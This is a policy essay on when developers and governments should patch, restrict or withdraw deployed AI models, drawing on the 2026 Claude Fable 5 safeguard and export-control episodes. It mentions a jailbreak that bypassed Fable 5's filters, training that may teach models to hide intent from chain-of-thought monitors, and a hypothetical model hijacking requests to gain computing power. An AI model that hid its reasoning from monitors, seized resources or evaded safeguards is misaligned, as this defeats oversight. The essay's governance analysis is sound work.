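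The card was accurate on this point, and critics could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard. But the disclosure was general and did not tell users which replies the safeguard had weakened. A researcher measuring Fable's skill at AI development could have recorded a poor score without knowing the safeguard had caused it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics raised this concern about academic benchmarking.

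Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so a visible one takes longer to build, while a hidden one could be narrower and produce very few false alarms (statement quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Fable's visible safeguards did produce some odd false alarms, including on 10 June, when they moved Understanding AI's reporter to a weaker model for asking "What is protein?"

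Late that evening, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. It apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Its system card, revised on 11 June, describes the new arrangement. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to the latest Claude Opus model and the user gets a notice. The main API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, though developers can choose automatic fallback instead.

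Withdrawing Fable 5 over this would have been excessive, because notices to users dealt with the main problem and the new design was only days away. Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped concealing it. Deployers who had tested the model on AI development tasks in the first days still needed to know that their results might be too low. They also needed the card's original wording to interpret those results, so a developer should keep earlier versions of a card available after revising it.

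Faults in training can be harder to assess. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that Anthropic disclosed with Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of training episodes, the reward system had access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such training may teach a model to keep signs of bad intentions out of its reasoning, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

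Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitoring the model's reasoning. If so, the release decision would probably have been the same, and disclosure was a proportionate response. If this monitoring had been the main protection against sabotage, Anthropic would have needed to restrict the model until it had another form of protection.

### When the card describes another model

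When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it promoted the model with a score earned by a different version. The score came from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. Meta's announcement, reproduced by Willison, attributed the rating of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". The Decoder (2025) reports that LMArena later criticised Meta for not making it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 comparisons, in which the experimental model tended to write longer replies with more formatting and emoticons.

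The downloadable version of Meta's Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A company choosing a chatbot from the leaderboard might well have picked another model had it seen that ranking. As with most overstated ability scores, the right remedy was a correction rather than a withdrawal.

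If Meta had made the same substitution in a safety test, the case for restriction would have been much stronger, because one version's reliable refusal of dangerous requests is little evidence that a version with different training will refuse them too. A developer that finds it has served an untested snapshot can switch to the tested one, as it would after any other untested change.

Outsiders would have difficulty discovering such a mismatch. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on their public disclosures, checking each provider's latest safety document for a unique identifier for the tested model, continued access to that model through the API, and enough detail to repeat the evaluation. No provider met all three conditions.

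| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compares safety results between versions | 6 |
| Names the tested snapshot | 1, in part |
| Ties its content policy to a particular version | 0 |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

Anthropic is the partial exception, because it names a fixed snapshot that customers can call. But some of its scores for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. The Fable 5 card similarly reports several biological tests of an earlier version without the usual refusal training. Anthropic expected the final model to have broadly similar abilities but did not compare the two directly. This is a reasonable way to look for dangerous knowledge, but it provides no evidence about what the released model will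 refuse.

OpenAI's GPT-5 card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but the company's API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, so an auditor cannot tell from the card which snapshot produced which score. A later OpenAI addendum gives dates, comparing the 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the one launched on 3 October. xAI states in its Grok 4.6 card that results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless it notes otherwise. Both practices make cards clearer, but customers still have to trust the developer's account.

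The full scorecard has 29 questions worth up to 37 points. The nine providers averaged 16.4, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Cohere scored 22, but earned a slightly higher percentage of its available points than OpenAI because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. Yet Cohere's terms forbid benchmarking, so a company can publish a great deal and still make it hard for others to check.

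Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts on four other criteria. Six hosts met three of the criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers, so a developer's model card may not describe the same weights on another host. A deployer should ask its host what precision it uses before relying on the developer's results.

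One person assigned all the scores. A co-author checked whether the cited evidence supported them, but did not score the companies independently. Small differences in the totals therefore mean little. The zeros are somewhat more reliable, because the researchers searched for counterexamples to each one. They used only public information, so a low score shows that outsiders cannot check a company's claims, but it is not evidence that the claims are false.

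A missing link between card and model cannot by itself be a ground for withdrawal, because every provider in the sample would then have to stop serving its models. A deployer needs some positive sign of a mismatch, such as a changelog entry or a clear change in its own test results. It can then ask which snapshot the provider tested, and restrict high-risk uses if it gets no satisfactory answer.

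### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, in its 2024 text, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including test results, up to date and to give it to the authorities on request. They must also give companies that build on a model current information about its abilities and limitations. A provider that learns of a missing limitation therefore cannot wait until the next release to add it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

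The duties apply to those documents, which may differ from the public model card. Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine a provider for intentional or negligent breaches, and for giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also request withdrawal under Article 93, but a false document does not automatically require it.

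Consumer-protection law uses a test similar to the one above. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits false or misleading information that is likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. It also covers omitting important information. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against claims or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Neither test requires proof that the company meant to deceive.

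These rules can apply to a model card that a company uses to sell a chatbot subscription. They help a hospital or bank in the EU less, because the directive protects people acting outside their trade or profession. Business customers have to rely more on their contracts. A hospital's contract could require the supplier to report any material error in the card within five working days, and to let the hospital end the contract without charge if the correction would have changed its choice.

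### Would penalties make developers publish less?

The longer a model card is, the more errors it is likely to contain. If each page had a 2% chance of containing an error, a 319-page card like Fable 5's would contain about six errors on average, while a six-page card like Grok 4.1's would usually contain none. If regulators or customers penalised every correction, developers that published more would be penalised more often and would have good reason to shorten their cards.

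Anthropic faced intense criticism within hours of disclosing an unpopular safeguard in Fable 5. Another developer could conclude that Anthropic should have left out the paragraph disclosing it. Redwood Research responded more usefully to the training fault. It criticised Anthropic's processes, but credited the company for reporting the problem and encouraged it to keep reporting such problems.

Removing all consequences for errors in a model card would leave deployers with documents that nobody has much reason to check. Penalties should depend on whether the developer knew a statement was false, how carefully it checked, and how quickly it told people after finding the error. California's SB 53 partly follows this approach. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable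 in the circumstances.

Such an exception does not stop a developer from publishing less to begin with. Regulators and large customers can discourage this by requiring model cards to state at least the tested snapshot, the languages covered, known limitations and active safeguards. A developer that omitted one of these would then be in a worse position than one that included it and later corrected a mistake.

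The decision to restrict or withdraw the model should be separate from any penalty. An honest mistake in the model card can hide a severe risk, and the developer's good faith does not protect users from it. A developer that lies about a coding score may deserve a fine even if the model is safe to keep using.

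## Choosing between a patch, a restriction and full withdrawal

A developer with grounds to act on a deployed model has to decide how much of the service to take away. It can patch the fault, for example by changing the system prompt or adding a filter, or it can restrict, roll back or suspend the model. The choice depends on how much harm each step would prevent, how many people would lose a working service, and how likely the fault is to be real.

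### Five kinds of correction

O'Brien and colleagues set out a graded approach in 2023, borrowing from the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents. They describe five kinds of "deployment correction":

- **Limits on users:** blocking known attackers, or admitting only approved customers.
- **Limits on frequency:** capping the number of prompts per hour, which suits harms that depend on volume, such as misinformation.
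- **Limits on features:** filtering dangerous output, turning off fine-tuning, or shortening the text the model can take into account.
- **Limits on uses:** banning high-stakes applications, or cutting the model off from tools such as web browsing.
- **Shutdown:** taking the model off the market, and in extreme cases destroying it or barring its return until an independent review approves.

A developer can combine these, for instance by letting only outside auditors fine-tune a model. The smaller steps are meant to make it easier to act early, because they disrupt fewer customers. But the order is only a rough guide to severity, since a user limit that leaves ten approved customers is close to a shutdown for everyone else.

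Full shutdown used to be easier. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic replies, and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days because it generated false information. Few products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more to shut models down as other businesses build on them.

### Four stages, partly adopted

The same framework divides the work into four stages. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, October 2023) found that the voluntary commitments leading developers made in July 2023 left considerable room for better monitoring and incident response after release. Developers have since filled part of the gap, as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* show.

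| Stage | What the developer does | What published policies include |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Identifies threats, writes triggers, arranges fallbacks with customers and decides who may act | Nine of twelve developers had thresholds for dangerous abilities by December 2025 |
| Monitoring | Collects reports and test results, and separates real incidents from false alarms | OpenAI uses automated monitoring and reports from staff, users, regulators and the press, then rates severity |
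| Execution | Contains the harm, fixes the cause, and informs authorities and customers | OpenAI has response teams; xAI may cut off accounts or temporarily shut down a whole system |
| Follow-up | Tests the repair, decides whether to restore service and reviews what went wrong | OpenAI and xAI may each hold a review afterwards |

OpenAI's framework does not cover fallbacks for customers or specify who may suspend a model when senior managers cannot be reached. xAI's policy allows the company to reverse the usual order in an emergency. If keeping a system running would make a catastrophe materially more likely, xAI may shut it down first and work out a narrower response later, but the policy does not require it to.

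Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, came closer to a graded scheme. If a model lacked required safeguards, Anthropic could use interim measures, such as blocking some replies or sending requests in a risky field to a less capable model. It promised to replace the model with one below the danger threshold if those measures were not enough, and to rehearse its response to severe jailbreaks. The main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contain neither promise. Anthropic may have kept some of this elsewhere, since Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that a separate plan describes how the company would respond to a safety incident.

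### Who should be able to stop a model

Published policies are clearer about who approves a release than about who can stop a model already in use. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

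These arrangements suit decisions that can wait a few days. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency that requires a faster response. At 1 a.m. a model starts hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power. When more than 3% of replies are marked unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that the system has been hacked, but does not yet know that the model is responsible. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the response plan and shuts the model down.

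A developer should have a named person on call at all hours who can suspend a model without asking permission. A committee should meet within a few hours to confirm, narrow or reverse the suspension, and should write down its reasons. If the committee doesn't meet in that time, the suspension should stand.

Medical trials work in a similar way. In 2020 AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly each paused a COVID-19 trial after a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the treatment was to blame. Either the company or an independent safety board can pause a trial. The board then investigates and recommends whether to restart, and regulators review its recommendation. Restarting takes longer than stopping, which makes sense when a pause does less harm than a mistaken restart. Pausing a widely used AI model does not always do less harm, so the committee needs a short deadline.

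Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt it, and Amazon's customer-service agents can remove a product from sale after reports of defects. Giving more people the authority to stop something makes it more likely that somebody acts, but also produces more false alarms. An AI developer could let any member of its response team turn off a single feature, but let only the person on call suspend the whole model.

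#### Conflicts of interest

The people who know a model best often have reasons to keep it running. A product manager may have a revenue target, and the executive who approved the release may not want to admit a mistake. Safety staff can have the opposite bias if they expect blame for every missed incident but none for a needless shutdown.

Anthropic bars the outside reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone who works there. No such rule could apply to its chief executive, who still makes the final decision. But its policy requires the board and the trust to explicitly approve a risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks.

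The pay of the person on call for incidents should not depend on how much the model is used, and whoever approved the release should not be able to reverse a suspension alone. The company should judge the on-call person's decisions by the evidence available at the time, even if the alarm proves false.

#### The deployer's right to stop

A deployer should be able to stop using a model without waiting for the developer to agree that anything is wrong, because the deployer's own risk may be much higher than average. Suppose a model gives 50 harmful replies in 5 million conversations a day, all of them about medicines. A health app with 20,000 of those conversations might receive ten of the harmful replies, a rate of one in 2,000 compared with one in 100,000 overall. The developer could reasonably patch the model while the app's owner switches it off. The contract should allow the owner to do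 so without a penalty, and the owner needs a fallback ready.

### A worked comparison

Take the same model, with one harmful reply per 100,000 conversations, or 50 a day. Assume that these replies are spread evenly through the day, that the previous version does not have the fault, and that the clock starts when the developer decides to act. Engineers can have a patch ready after six hours that removes 80% of the harmful replies, and can complete a rollback after 24 hours. If they do both, the number of harmful replies in the first day is:

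50 × 6/24 + 50 × 18/24 × 0.2 = 12.5 + 7.5 = 20

| Response | Harmful replies in the first 24 hours | Conversations stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback alone, with all traffic moving at the end | 50 | None |
| Patch at 6 hours, rollback complete at 24 hours | 20 | None |
| Suspension for 6 hours, then the patch and rollback | 7.5 | 1.25 million |
| Suspension for 24 hours, until the rollback is complete | 0 | 5 million |

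If the rollback moved traffic steadily instead of all at the end, there would still be 25 harmful replies with the rollback alone and about 14 with the rollback and the patch together. OpenAI combined the two for GPT-4o in April 2025, when it changed the system prompt before restoring the earlier version.

Compared with the patch and rollback, suspending the model for the whole day stops 250,000 conversations for each harmful reply it prevents. The figure is 100,000 during the first six hours and 500,000 once the patch is in place. A developer that suspends the model should therefore consider bringing it back as soon as a working patch is ready.

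A well-targeted restriction can do better than any of these. If all the harmful replies come from a feature that accounts for 2% of conversations, turning that feature off at once prevents all 50 harmful replies and stops only 100,000 conversations a day. That is 5,000 conversations for each of the 20 harmful replies that the patch and rollback would have let through. However, it is difficult to know early enough that the fault is confined to that feature.

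The disruption people will accept depends on the severity of the harm. Few would interrupt 250,000 conversations to prevent one flattering reply, but many would do so to keep weapon instructions from one attacker. The conversations also differ in importance, from idle chat to hospital work.

If there is an even chance that the patch does nothing, the expected number of harmful replies rises from 20 to 35. That is still fewer than the 50 expected without the patch, provided that work on the patch does not delay the rollback. Each hour of delay adds 1.25 harmful replies on average, so a 12-hour delay would cancel the benefit. Where possible, separate teams should work on the patch and the rollback.

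Engineers also need a quick way to check the patch. They should try prompts that produced the fault before, including some that they did not use when designing the patch. Finding no harmful replies in a random sample of 10,000 conversations would be almost no evidence that the patch works, because they would expect only 0.1 even without it.

If the previous version has a different fault that produces 20 equally harmful replies a day, rolling back would double the harm, because the patched model produces only ten. If the patch removed only half the harmful replies, it would leave 25 a day, and rolling back would be slightly better. A less capable fallback may also make more ordinary mistakes. One extra error per 1,000 conversations would mean 5,000 a day, which could outweigh the benefit of removing a mild fault.

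### How much proof each step needs

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering, and a high one for shutdown. A simple calculation explains why. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, B the harm a step would prevent if it is, and C the harm done by the step itself. The step is worth taking if p × B is greater than C, or:

p > C/B

Suppose the developer judges one harmful reply to be as bad as a million interrupted conversations. Suspending the model for a full day interrupts 5 million conversations and, if the fault is real, prevents 20 harmful replies that would still occur with the patch and rollback. The suspension is justified if the probability that the fault is real exceeds 5/20, or 25%. For a two-hour suspension before the patch is ready, the threshold is only 10%, because harmful replies are most frequent then. For turning off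 the affected feature, the threshold is 0.5%.

If the imagined harm is large enough, the formula would justify a shutdown even on the basis of a rumour. Developers should therefore also set a minimum standard of evidence for each step.

| Step | Minimum evidence | Who may take it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter a kind of reply or block an account | One credible report or a clear automated alert | An automated system or any analyst |
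| Turn off a feature | One confirmed severe case, or a milder fault above its trigger | Any member of the response team |
| Suspend the model for a few hours | Credible signs of severe harm that no narrower step would stop | The person on call |
| Extend the suspension | A second team has reproduced the fault, or nobody has yet been able to test for it safely | The committee |
| Withdraw the model permanently | Repairs have failed, and no restriction would make the model safe enough | The chief executive, on the committee's advice |

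OpenAI applied a low standard of proof when it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. After early tests in August 2026, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had not made a final finding when it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that further tests had confirmed the level.

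The early restriction would have been reasonable even if the later tests had gone the other way, because Astra had no customers and pausing some of the work did little harm. "We cannot rule it out" is a weaker reason for switching off a model that millions of people use, and the US government and Anthropic disagreed over how much proof was enough for Fable 5.

### Acting too soon and patching for too long

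Withdrawing a model on weak evidence interrupts useful work and may send customers to a less careful developer. Frequent false alarms also make staff slower to respond to real ones. But some needless suspensions are unavoidable. A developer that suspends a model whenever the probability of a severe fault reaches 25% could be following a sensible rule even if up to three in four suspensions prove needless. It should record these cases, look for less disruptive ways to check the same warning signs, and keep the suspensions short.

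Repeated patching is harder to recognise as a mistake because each patch looks reasonable on its own. In the example above, the patched model without a rollback gives 20 harmful replies on the first day and ten each day after that. By the end of the fourth day the total is 50, as many as a rollback alone would have allowed. If engineers keep promising a better patch tomorrow, the model can stay in use for weeks without anyone deciding that ten harmful replies a day are acceptable.

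Patching is especially weak against attackers who adapt. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, attackers use a leaked model to devise prompts that defeat a company's filters faster than it can repair them. The company considers keeping access open for trusted customers, but removes all access because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

A developer can guard against endless patching by setting a limit before it releases the first patch. It might decide that if harmful replies have not fallen by 80% within 12 hours, or if attackers get around a second patch, the person on call will restrict the model or start a rollback without another meeting. For the most severe harms, the limit should be one failed patch.

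### What advance commitments can and cannot fix

Before an incident, a developer can commit to rules on who has authority, what evidence is enough and when patching must stop. These commitments also let it prepare its customers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that allow emergency restrictions and make exceptions to guarantees of continuous service. Otherwise, to avoid paying compensation, a company might bring back a dangerous model too early.

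Published commitments can have legal force. Anthropic, which endorsed California's SB 53, says the law holds developers to the commitments in their safety frameworks, with financial penalties if they break them. But a company that says only that it "may" shut down a system has promised very little.

No list of triggers will cover every fault, so the person on call needs the power to act when no trigger has been met. Commitments also need a budget. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%.

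Competition is a harder problem. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had changed its rules so that it might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's policy once committed the company to keeping risk at acceptable levels whatever other developers did. In 2026 it stopped making that commitment unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

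That argument is more persuasive for a long pause in development than for withdrawing one faulty version. A developer that rolls back a model for a week keeps most of its business and can continue its safety research. The argument is stronger when all of a developer's models share the fault and it has nothing safe to offer instead. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool some of the losses from such withdrawals, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. The club would need rules to stop members from taking less care because they are insured.

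Developers can also rewrite their commitments. Some changes are improvements, since a rule written two years ago may not fit current models. But a developer might loosen a rule during an incident because following it has become inconvenient. SB 53 gives large developers 30 days to publish a material change to their framework and the reasons for it, so the disclosure could come after the incident is over. A developer could remove the temptation to loosen a rule during an incident by promising to apply any weaker rule only to incidents that begin after the rule is published.

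## Withdrawals ordered by governments

A government can restrict a deployed model, although a developer's plan for a faulty model assumes that the developer will choose the response. In June 2026 the US government used export law, which Congress had not written with chatbots in mind, to bar Anthropic from offering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic took both models offline worldwide, and the government fully lifted the order 18 days later.

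### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had strong filters against dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. A person close to the company, quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before the release and received its approval.

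*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on an unrelated call with White House officials. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy added that the cyber capabilities of other developers' leading models were also a concern.

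On Friday 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. Accounts of the next few hours differ. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier warning and set a 90-minute deadline. The privacy association IAPP reports that officials told Politico they had resorted to export controls only after "begging them for hours". *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. These accounts are compatible if the deadline came after several hours of calls.

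The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign national, including its own employees, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by 10 pm. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed in service.

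An order aimed at some users can become a full withdrawal if the developer cannot tell them apart from the rest. Checking passports at sign-up would not have been enough, because many customers are companies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in its client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that the restriction could also apply to an internal tool that passes a foreign employee's requests to the model. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to rely on its business customers to screen their own staff that evening.

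### What Amazon had found

Weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 identified with Amazon's technique. Anthropic found that even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in the report.

Anthropic attributed the bypass to the way it had set Fable 5's filters. To let fewer dangerous requests through, the filters also block a wide range of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique bypassed the filters only within this margin, so it yielded only routine help that the filters would normally refuse out of caution.

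Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but some outsiders supported it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. SC Media reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group. Their signatures are weaker evidence than repeating the tests would be. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions at least one security researcher who had seen the underlying work and considered it defensive research rather than a jailbreak.

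The comparison shows that weaker models could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but an attacker might try the same technique on harder targets that only a Mythos-class model could handle. Nolan reports that an official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed the capability level Mythos had reached. On this view, the danger was the model itself, so even a small gap in its filters was cause for concern.

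Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon for about two weeks, then reported that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos. It did not describe any tests of the technique on harder tasks, which could have settled the matter. Its stronger evidence came from before the launch, when government, private and internal testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak.

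### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Beyond the jailbreak, Lutnick's letter cited officials' fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Sacks said that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not say what evidence supported this. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion.

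In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered questions from a House committee. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, a poor opinion of the safeguards does not explain the order, though CAISI may still have considered the remaining risk too high for such a capable model. A published assessment would have shown whether it did.

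The two sides already distrusted each other. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Officials were also unhappy about who had access to Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order, while Sacks denied that it was connected to the Pentagon dispute. The security concern may have been sincere, but it is hard for outsiders to trust a decision made in private between hostile parties.

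Anthropic objected to treating one narrow finding as "cause for recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps. This is a good argument against a rule that any jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model, but it is less persuasive against a rule limited to models above a certain capability level, which is closer to what the official described to Axios. Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so under a law with a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

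### Is using a hosted model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that certain exports need a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of use by military intelligence in particular countries. This notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately and without public consultation.

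Export law usually applies when someone sends or hands over an item. Users of Fable 5 send requests and get replies, while the weights stay on the host's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to do so.

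The department could argue that access gives away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States the human-readable source code of a controlled program can count as an export, but giving them the finished program does not, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. If the law disregards that possibility, it is hard to see why it should treat distillation differently.

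Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal basis was at least plausible. A model's reply could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks, which would support blocking dangerous replies. To justify barring foreigners from the models altogether, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were not good enough to block those replies. The legal question therefore depends on the same disputed facts as the technical one.

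The order was also much broader than the military-intelligence rule it cited. That rule is about particular countries, but the ban applied equally to a German hospital and a Canadian software tester. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, which makes technology for lawsuits and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's legal authority. A week later the department ended the suspension itself.

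### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it without a licence to organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use it again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, but a list of known organisations is much easier to supervise than the general public.

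On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft needed Anthropic to re-enable it on those platforms. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the commitments behind the decision were that Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

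The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. In a very small share of cases Fable 5 may still reply, but Anthropic says the information is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic gave no figure for variations on the technique, which attackers would try.

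The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. If the classifier wrongly flagged one extra request in 200, a programming team that sent 1,000 requests a day would have five more sent to a weaker model. That may be acceptable, but a deployer that had tested Fable 5 on coding tasks in early June would need to repeat those tests.

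Anthropic also made broader promises to the US government:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, officials will get early access to the model and its safeguards so that they can test both before release.
- Anthropic will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
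- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard, alongside the scale for grading jailbreaks described earlier.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Relations later improved, and in September Lutnick said that Anthropic had done what the government asked and "We trust Anthropic", as quoted in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Personal trust is a weak basis for planning, though, because a new dispute could end it and it does not extend to other developers.

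### Calls for a law with graded remedies

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions about the rules the department had followed, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), a letter dated 18 June. They asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, who could restore access, and by what criteria. The question about criteria mattered most to Anthropic at the time, because a developer cannot fix a model to meet a standard it has not been given.

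Ten days before the export order, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part. After what happened to Fable 5, developers may not feel free to decline.

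In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes an agency with its own legal powers and a range of remedies. The agency might require a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, or narrower access and more detailed logs if a model gave moderate help with misuse. If attackers could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the agency could temporarily restrict the model. It would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security. It would have 72 hours to check the claimed threat before imposing a temporary order, and 30 days to give its reasons in writing.

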